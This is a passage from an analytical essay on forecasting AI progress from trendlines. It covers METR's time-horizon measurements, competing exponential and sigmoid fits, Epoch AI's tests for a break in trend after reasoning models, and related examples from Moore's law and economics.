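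Alexander proposed treating the trend as a control system, like a thermostat. Suppose voters insist on air that is 2% cleaner every year. After a year with a 10% improvement, campaigners lose interest and progress stops for a while. After a bad year, they threaten politicians until somebody passes an emergency measure. Pollution falls steadily, and if one law hadn't passed, another would have had the same effect. An unexpected new filter might then lead to cheaper cars instead of cleaner air. Alexander worried that this reasoning could excuse any failed policy, and he didn't know how to tell a policy that failed from one whose effect had been offset. One of his readers suggested comparing countries that passed similar laws at different times. Another pointed out that regulators had set the limits for the four pollutants on the chart in the 1970s, so a smooth line through the 1990 amendments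 was little evidence of whether limits work.

Ryan Greenblatt applied the idea to AI in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. Researchers who want to publish need to beat the current record, but they gain little by beating it by a wide margin. One of his examples is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers. It was a large advance, and later networks would perform much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it cut the best top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that its developers stopped tuning once they had the record.

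The incentive doesn't always keep the line straight. AlexNet beat its nearest rival by almost ten points, and Greenblatt names ResNet as an exception because beating the record by a lot was easy. The smoothness would also disappear if the rewards changed. A company competing for customers or military contracts has good reason to push a new method as far as it will go, so Greenblatt warns against assuming that AI progress in general will be as smooth as progress on benchmarks. Researchers can also lose interest in a benchmark, and its line then goes flat while the field keeps advancing.

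In a companion post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, Greenblatt lists further possible explanations. One is that many parts are being improved at once, as in an airliner, so gains and disappointments cancel out, though current AI systems have fewer parts worth improving separately. Another is that a field's knowledge grows at the steady rate at which people learn. A third is that most discoveries are small. He calls the post exploratory and says the idea about knowledge is very hard to test.

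### Why new methods rarely arrive far ahead of the line

A commenter in the 2021 discussion put it to Gwern that if progress depends on separate discoveries, some of them should come early. If AlphaGo's method and the older tree search were unrelated, the stronger one should have come first about half the time, and the record would then have jumped.

The argument is stronger with more methods. Suppose five methods have best possible scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and people discover them in random order. There is a 60% chance that the first one reaches at least 60. A method that scores lower than an earlier one never sets a record, so on average only 2.3 of the five would appear on the chart. Real records usually have many small steps, so something must be causing people to discover methods roughly in order from lowest to highest best possible score.

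The most likely explanation is computing power, which the same commenter suggested. A method that needs a great deal of computing power loses to a simpler one until computers are fast enough. Neural networks, for example, won ImageNet decades after they were invented. If computing power determines the order in which methods succeed, a forecaster can have some confidence in the line without knowing the next method, as long as computing power keeps growing and people keep trying new things.

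Christiano offered another reason. New methods usually start out worse than old ones but improve faster, so they pass the record gradually instead of jumping far beyond it. He was answering a comparison with horses, which breeders made about a quarter faster from the mid-1800s onwards, a gain that the car made irrelevant to transport. Christiano recalled that there had been plenty of bad cars before there were good ones. His opponent replied that this strengthens the case for sudden change, because few people invest in a method while it is worse than the record holder. When it finally wins, money and talent move over quickly, and progress speeds up. ImageNet after 2012 looks much like this.

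Alexander thinks the next method may also arrive on time because laboratories look for one when they need it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while enlarging language models still works. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already have. Whichever one succeeded could use all the computing power built up for the old approach, so progress would resume roughly where it stopped. He notes that ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but that developers spent most of those years scaling up, which they would not have to repeat.

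This is plausible for AI now, which has more researchers and money than ever. But it assumes that one of the proposals works. That didn't happen with airspeed, where the next step was too expensive for the benefit, and according to Gwern, the older Go programs stagnated for a time before AlphaGo.

### Moore's law

Moore's law also gives the best practical reply to Gwern's demand for a cause, because people could use the law without knowing what kept it going. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965 from only a handful of data points. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as an observation, not a law of nature, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over fifty years, doubling at that rate multiplies the number by more than 30 million. An expert who listed the obstacles in 1975 might have been more pessimistic,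 and less accurate, than someone who extended the line.

Moore's law, however, held partly because the industry worked to meet the forecast. Van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes Moore saying that the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress." Chip companies planned around the target and fell behind their rivals if they missed it. Nobody was committed in the same way to top-5 error falling by a ninth each year, so the success of Moore's law is weaker evidence for other trendlines than it appears.

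Chips also show how a change in underlying causes can stop one trend but not another. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could run chips faster without overheating them. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds, which had been rising for as long as transistor counts, soon levelled off. Transistor counts kept rising because engineers found other ways to use the extra transistors, such as putting several processors on one chip. Someone who understood the physics could have predicted that clock speeds would stall, but would have been wrong to conclude that Moore's law was over.

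### Predicting and explaining

Economists ran into a similar problem. In the 1960s, figures from several countries showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Some policymakers thought they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended on people not expecting prices to rise so fast. Once workers and companies expected inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

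In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique. A regularity in past data may predict well while the behaviour that produces it stays the same, but fail when a new policy changes that behaviour. In 1965 a forecaster could reasonably have used the old pattern to predict next year's unemployment, but not to predict the effect of deliberately raising inflation.

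The same distinction settles much of the argument between Gwern and the people who extend trendlines. Some forecasts need a cause and some don't.

| Forecast | Does it need a cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's value of a metric that people are still trying to improve | Usually not | What produced the recent values will probably last another year |
| The value in ten years | Yes | Some causes, such as spending that triples every year, cannot last that long |
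| The value if governments limit computing power | Yes | The limit would remove part of what produced the line |
| Which method, skills or hardware the field will need | Yes | The line combines the results of every method |
| Whether a stall is temporary | Yes | A pause and a permanent ceiling look the same at first |

Knowing the cause of a trend is most useful when it reveals a limit. Alexander uses epidemics as his example. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people in a city of a million, and the number doubles every week. The line would stay straight on a logarithmic chart for weeks, with no sign of a slowdown. But ten more doublings would infect more people than live in the city, so growth has to slow within ten weeks. That limit comes from the size of the population, which isn't on the chart.

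AI forecasters have some equivalents. They can estimate the number and cost of the data centres companies are building, which puts bounds on computing power for a few years. But nobody has established why scaling laws hold or how many useful methods remain to be found. A forecaster who considers only the causes that people understand is likely to expect the line to end too soon, because each of those causes has a visible limit and the forecast leaves out whatever researchers will try next.

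## Choosing the curve

A forecaster who understands what has been driving a metric still has to decide which curve to fit to its past values. Several curves usually fit about equally well but give different forecasts. For example, researchers have fitted straight lines, S-curves and faster-than-exponential curves to the same points on METR's chart of time horizons, the AI trendline that people now cite most. The choice also matters outside research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

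### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

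METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 60 minutes and β at 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means the fitted horizon grows exponentially.

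AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### One chart, three slopes

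METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Ge and colleagues, the straight line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also mattered, because the old collection had given 165 and 109 days for those last two periods.

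The newest models are hard to measure even with the larger collection of tasks. After correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR now notes on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

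The intervals are wide because METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate its upper limit. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few to mark that limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The table below projects time horizons, in hours, along METR's three slopes. Each projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a time horizon that METR estimated at 5.3 hours.

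| Slope | Early Feb 2026 | Early May 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days (models since 2019) | 7 | 10 | 22 | 80 |
| Doubling every 131 days (models since 2023) | 8 | 13 | 45 | 310 |
| Doubling every 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 | 19 | 120 | 2,100 |
| METR's estimate | 12 (5.3 to 66) | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) | – | – |

All three forecasts fall inside METR's intervals for both new models, so we can't use those results to determine which slope is right. The forecasts for the end of 2027 are two working weeks, two working months and one working year. They all come from exponential curves through the same set of points, and the curves differ only in how much history the forecaster includes. We need a separate test of whether the faster recent slopes are a lasting break in trend.

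Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, tried to allow for this. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run slope alone implied slightly under 20 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, reports a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it can't independently confirm the trend.

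### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the same data support a levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid with adjustable ceiling, steepness and timing to METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. METR had tried a sigmoid in 2025 and found a turning point (where growth per month stops increasing and starts to shrink) far in the future. In the new fit, the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

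A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its turning point. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fitted ceiling must be between three and four hours.

The sigmoid also fits much better by the measure they chose, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. The errors must be in squared minutes, because the horizons were all under three hours. Their square roots give typical misses of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

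But METR chose its line to fit the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues chose theirs to fit the horizons themselves, and these criteria favor different curves. Suppose four models have horizons of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes, and we compare two candidate curves.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean squared error in minutes | Mean squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
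| Measured | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | | |
| Curve A | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Curve B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 16 | 9.6 |

Curve B fits much better when error is measured in minutes, although it shows no progress over the first three models and is fifty times too high for the first. Only the last model has much effect on this comparison, because only its horizon is long enough to produce a large error in minutes. On the logarithmic scale, where an error of one means being off by a factor of two, curve A fits better by an even larger margin.

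The logarithmic scale suits these data better because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the estimates. METR put the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The second interval is about a hundred times as wide in minutes, but in both cases the truth could be about twice or half the estimate. In a fit in minutes, a 50-minute miss on Opus 4.5 counts far more than missing GPT-4 altogether, though 50 minutes is well within the noise. The difference between typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes is also well within the noise, since METR's interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the sigmoid's data, ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

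Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the comparison of errors isn't fair because the methods optimised different things. Their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier, and they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the sigmoid as an alternative that deserves equal attention. *Position*, the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but in its abstract they still describe their aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

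### How the sigmoid fared

The first test was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released days after the last model in the data. METR published its estimate in December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the preprint appeared. On the old tasks the estimate was 289 minutes, well above the sigmoid's ceiling, but the interval extended down to 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out the curve.

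Two later models exceeded the ceiling. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was at least three times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview was at least four times. Some of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, which gave longer horizons for the same recent models, up to 55% longer for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% puts it at roughly five to six hours. That is about the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, but the lower end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. METR's warning about long horizons doesn't resolve this conflict with the sigmoid, since it mostly concerns how far above 16 hours a model might be.

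METR's own seven-month line did almost as badly as the sigmoid, which predicted a slowdown when progress was speeding up. A forecaster in March 2025 who doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon every seven months would have predicted about three hours for February 2026 and four for May. METR later estimated 12 hours for February and at least 16 for May.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, in the spirit of their theorem about products of S-curves. They put the first turning point at 21 November 2024 and the second at 6 June 2026, and attribute most of the gains in between to reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the results from the spring hardly test it. However, a sigmoid can at most double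 after its turning point. If the leading horizon grows to much more than twice its mid-2026 level, this model is wrong too, unless a new method as important as reasoning has arrived, which Ge and colleagues allow for.

METR's newest data suggest more growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update on public models, included tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding as continued exponential improvement in some abilities, with weaker results on work that needs judgement. Five months is a short time to see a sigmoid flatten, but nothing in that summary suggests this one has begun to.

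### Why METR does not fit an S-curve

METR says it left a logistic curve off its chart because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data can greatly shift the estimated ceiling.

The second reason follows from the formula. If *E* is the value an exponential would have reached by some date and *C* is the ceiling, the matching S-curve has the value

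*S* = *E* ÷ (1 + *E* ÷ *C*)

The S-curve is 9% below the exponential when the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, 33% below when it has reached half the ceiling, and 50% below when it has reached the ceiling. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two, so one new result would not reveal the bend before that last point. Averaging over several models helps somewhat.

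So METR's first reason, that the trend hasn't slowed, is evidence against a ceiling close to present horizons but almost no evidence against one ten times higher. The second reason is a good argument against quoting any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. A reader who sees only a straight line on the chart could easily assume that METR had ruled out a ceiling.

### Four curves that fit equally well

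*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's results on individual tasks using item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index. Unlike METR's method, this method lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The analysis is Bayesian: it starts with a range of assumptions and uses the data to narrow them.

The author tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to METR's exponential growth in time horizons. A quadratic accelerates, so horizons grow faster than exponentially. A power law can speed up or slow down, and the fitted one speeds up. The fourth is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each reaches two thresholds at 50% success, with the 95% range for the second. Some forecasters have used a horizon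 of 125 years as the threshold for AI that could take over coding.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

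The three rising curves give dates for the one-month horizon that differ by no more than ten months. For the 125-year horizon, their combined ranges run from mid-2028 to late 2033. Another curve reaches infinity on a definite date, but fitting it to the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions.

The measure of fit helps explain the tie. The author compared the curves by leaving out individual results and predicting them from the rest. This checks whether a curve describes the period it was fitted to, as any reasonably flexible curve can, but not whether it can forecast the results of future models.

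A METR researcher objected in the comments that the post used only the newer data, which don't go back to GPT-2. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole record best. The post's author added the older models and found that the shapes still fitted about equally well, but none fitted a kink in mid-2024 well. The author preferred the shorter record because models that old add little to forecasts of future ones. This is again a choice about how much history to include, which the data don't determine.

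They also argued about the 80% time horizon, which depends heavily on how it is defined. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. The post gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks pull the average down. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got figures about twice METR's. Such gaps affect forecast dates less than one might expect. If every horizon were ten times too high, a threshold would be reached 3.3 doublings later, or about 14 months at the post's doubling time of 4.3 months.

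### The weakest points are the ones that matter most

The curves separate at the longest horizons, where there is the least evidence. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more. The other times are estimates, and the statistician had heard that when a task had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

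In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the times people take to complete tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

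An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time, because it raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the one on the chart. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and asked METR for it.

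Task length may also be an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of late 2024, so some of the steep growth in that period may come from the tasks rather than from better models. Above 30 minutes the scale is close to even, so this is less of a problem when extending the line from today's models.

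Some critics doubt that the vertical axis is worth extrapolating. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the estimates of how long people take to do them come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

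Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates in METR's units are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The essay adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

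OpenAI's data at lower success rates look more like METR's trend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run slope, though it starts from a much lower level. The essay and the METR chart may both be right if agents are quickly becoming able to do long tasks sometimes but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones. A forecaster then has to decide which of the two to predict.

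### Testing a curve before using it

The fairest test of a curve is to fit it to the earlier results only and compare its forecasts with the later ones. A closer fit to the points already on the chart is weak evidence, since adding parameters nearly always improves it. The sigmoid fit the old data better than METR's line by a factor of twelve, but its forecasts for later models were far off. Forecasters should make the comparison on a scale where the noise is roughly constant, which for time horizons is logarithmic. They should also use the same tasks throughout, because METR's switch to new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% even though the model had not changed.

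Few series are long enough to test this way more than once or twice, so several curves will often survive. A forecaster should show all of them, including one that levels off. Reasons from outside the chart can then give some curves more weight. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, read the data of early 2026 as growth of about ten times a year, but expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly from a small base. That forecast might be wrong, but people can check its proposed cause before growth slows.

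The surviving curves give similar forecasts at first. Lines that start from the same model and double every 196 and every 89 days are a factor of two apart after a little over five months. With doubling times of 196 and 131 days, reaching that gap takes about 13 months. A factor of two is roughly the uncertainty in METR's estimate for one model, so within those periods it hardly matters which line a forecaster picks. Someone who can't choose among the three slopes could reasonably give a single figure for the next five months. For the end of 2027, they would have to give a range from two weeks to a year of work, and add that even the lower figure could be too high if progress follows an S-curve.

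## Testing for a break in trend

METR's trendline gets steeper the later it starts. Progress may have sped up after 2023, or a few recent models may have done well by luck. A forecaster who extends the steeper trend assumes that the speed-up is real and will last.

A lasting change of pace and a lucky result look the same at first. Suppose a test produces a score every six months, and the first five scores are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15. One forecaster attributes the 15 to noise, fits a straight line through all five scores and predicts 15.8 for the sixth. Another thinks the pace has doubled and predicts 17. The second forecaster's line passes through all five scores, but this doesn't show that the pace changed, because a line with a bend just before its last point can always pass through that point. The sixth score is better evidence. A score of 17 would match the bent line and be 1.2 above the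 straight one, while a score of 15 would be 0.8 below the straight line and 2 below the bent one.

### Epoch AI's test

The most thorough test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It compared eight candidate curves on each of four metrics: Epoch's own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a coding test.

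One candidate was a single straight line. Another was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024) and one for all other models. A third was a line with at most one bend, which the software added only if the improvement in fit justified the extra parameters. The other five curved upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola. None of the eight was an S-curve, so the study could not have detected progress levelling off towards a ceiling.

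The procedure had four steps.

1. Fit every curve to the early data only. For the capabilities index, the first cutoff was June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of the following six months. Square the misses, average them and take the square root.
3. Add the next result to the early data and repeat until the data run out. The curve with the lowest average error wins.
4. Remove one result at a time and check whether the same curve still wins. Any rival that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves.

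Epoch also scored the curves over other periods, from the next model alone up to a year ahead, but it chose six months as the main one in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most striking result. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies that release models more often set more records, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

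The last step is less strict than it sounds when there are 20 results or fewer. Each removal then makes up at least 5% of the trials, so removing a single influential model is enough to admit a rival. Epoch calls the method approximate and does not present it as a formal statistical test.

### What Epoch found

Progress sped up on three of the four metrics. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On each metric alone, several of the upward curves also predicted well, so Epoch did not commit to a precise growth rate.

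A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best, with no break in trend. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions unlike those companies have been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both, so it is easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning (RL), and companies have worked hard to do so. Progress may have changed much less on work that is harder to check. Epoch also can't isolate the cause of the speedup, because companies made several changes within a few months. They began giving models more computing power while answering, used much more RL and trained models to write out their reasoning. The term "reasoning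 models" covers all three changes.

I think the test is also weak because the people choosing the curves already knew the later scores, even though Epoch fitted the curves without them. In June 2024 no forecaster would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released. The success of the paired lines therefore shows that they describe what happened, but it is little evidence that anyone could have forecast it. This objection applies less to the upward curves, which require no knowledge of reasoning models, and several of them also did well.

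### How big was the break?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, using only models that set a record for their group when they came out. The slower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which is the first of the ten points on that line and came out much earlier than the other nine. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record.

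Refitting the line without GPT-4 gives 10.8 points a year and reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. GPT-4 was a real model that anyone could use, which is a reason to keep it in the data. But if it came unusually early, some of the slow progress after it was the rest of the field catching up.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, required the two lines to meet. The best date for the bend was 8 April 2024.

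| Fit to Epoch's index | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected lines | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Two separate lines | 6 | 14 | 2.2 |
| Two separate lines, without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14 | 1.3 |

Epoch repeated the earlier analysis on thousands of random resamples of its data. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 90% of the resamples on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter measure. That is good evidence of a break, but it rests on only 17 record-setting models.

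Even the latest of these dates is before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, probably because the lines are required to meet. Reasoning models began with a jump, and a connected line can reach their level only by starting to climb earlier. Epoch's September line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the line for other models in early February 2024. Forecasters should therefore be careful about attributing a bend to an event just because it happened near the bend's estimated date.

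### METR's doubling times

METR's data also point to a speed-up, though the result depends on which set of tasks is used. For models since 2023, the old set gave a confidence interval for the doubling time of 129 to 211 days. That interval includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so the speed-up could have been noise. The enlarged set gives an estimate of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, which excludes 196.

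The two calculations used mostly the same models. According to METR, the new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The trendline became steeper because the earlier estimates fell and the later ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but that they probably differ somewhat in difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The direction of the change is fairly certain, because both collections gave a faster recent pace, but its size is much less certain.

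### Why a test for jumps would miss it

The jump in scores when reasoning models arrived was too small to count as remarkable under AI Impacts' procedure, whose lowest threshold is a discontinuity of ten years. The best score on Epoch's index before reasoning models was 130.0, in June 2024, and progress since GPT-4 had averaged 3.0 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, a gain of 6.6 points, or 2.2 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about two years.

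The gap then kept growing, so the lasting change was in the slope, as with AlexNet. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, extended to 9 June 2026, reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, almost three years ahead of the old line after 21 months.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Most of the evidence came later. METR's original report of March 2025 noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported this. Epoch published its first analysis after the December 2025 data were in, more than a year and a half after its date for the break. Results on METR's new tasks confirmed the faster pace a month later.

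People who followed the trend underestimated the pace. Extending Epoch's index from June 2024 at its rate since GPT-4 would have given a score of about 136 two years later, 26 points too low. (Epoch calculated these scores later, so no one could have made this exact forecast at the time.) The first reasoning model, o1-mini, would not have shown a clear break, because its score of 136.6 was still within the range that Epoch's fit gives for the next model on the old trend. The full version of o1, in December 2024, was the first to score clearly above that range.

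The sceptics of the time did no better. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. They may have been partly right about pretraining, since OpenAI's perplexity figures improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but they were wrong to expect the whole field to slow down with it. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), much of the public debate in 2025 was still about whether AI was slowing down, while METR's leading time horizon rose from 41 minutes to nearly three hours.

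Gwern's stacked sigmoids describe this episode well, but in 2024 they would have been equally compatible with a stall.

### Will the faster pace fade?

*METR Time Horizons* expects the trend to slow once RL is no longer a small part of the computing budget. Suppose RL takes 10% of a company's training budget and grows tenfold a year, while the budget grows fourfold. RL's share is 25% after one year and 62.5% after two. In the third year RL can grow at most 6.4-fold, even if it takes the entire budget. After that it can grow no faster than the budget, so if RL drives progress, progress slows too.

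Even if the faster pace faded, the gains already made would remain. By the post's calculation, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than doubling every seven months, equal to roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their old slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The author wanted more data, since the 50% horizons showed no such clear change.

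The forecast slowdown has not appeared so far. On Epoch's index, all thirteen record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 lie close to one straight line. If anything, progress has sped up, from 12.7 points a year before October 2025 to 18.3 after it, a ratio of 1.4, though the later figure covers only eight months. The post's forecast runs until 2027, and its argument about the budget still applies to any company that keeps raising RL's share.

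### A company that tests itself

Anthropic now checks its own models for a break in trend, using an internal version of Epoch's index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the test, in which Anthropic picks an earlier model as the dividing point, fits a line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

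For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the dividing point. Ratios vary this much when the later line has only a few points, because one strong model at the end can steepen it. Mythos Preview was nearly six points above Anthropic's earlier trend, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was one point above it. That suggested a one-off gain, but Opus 4.7 did not enter the calculation because it set no record. Todd adds that outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch's public index.

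METR doubted that such evidence could be very strong. Anthropic's February risk report had relied partly on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and in May METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the argument neglected how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

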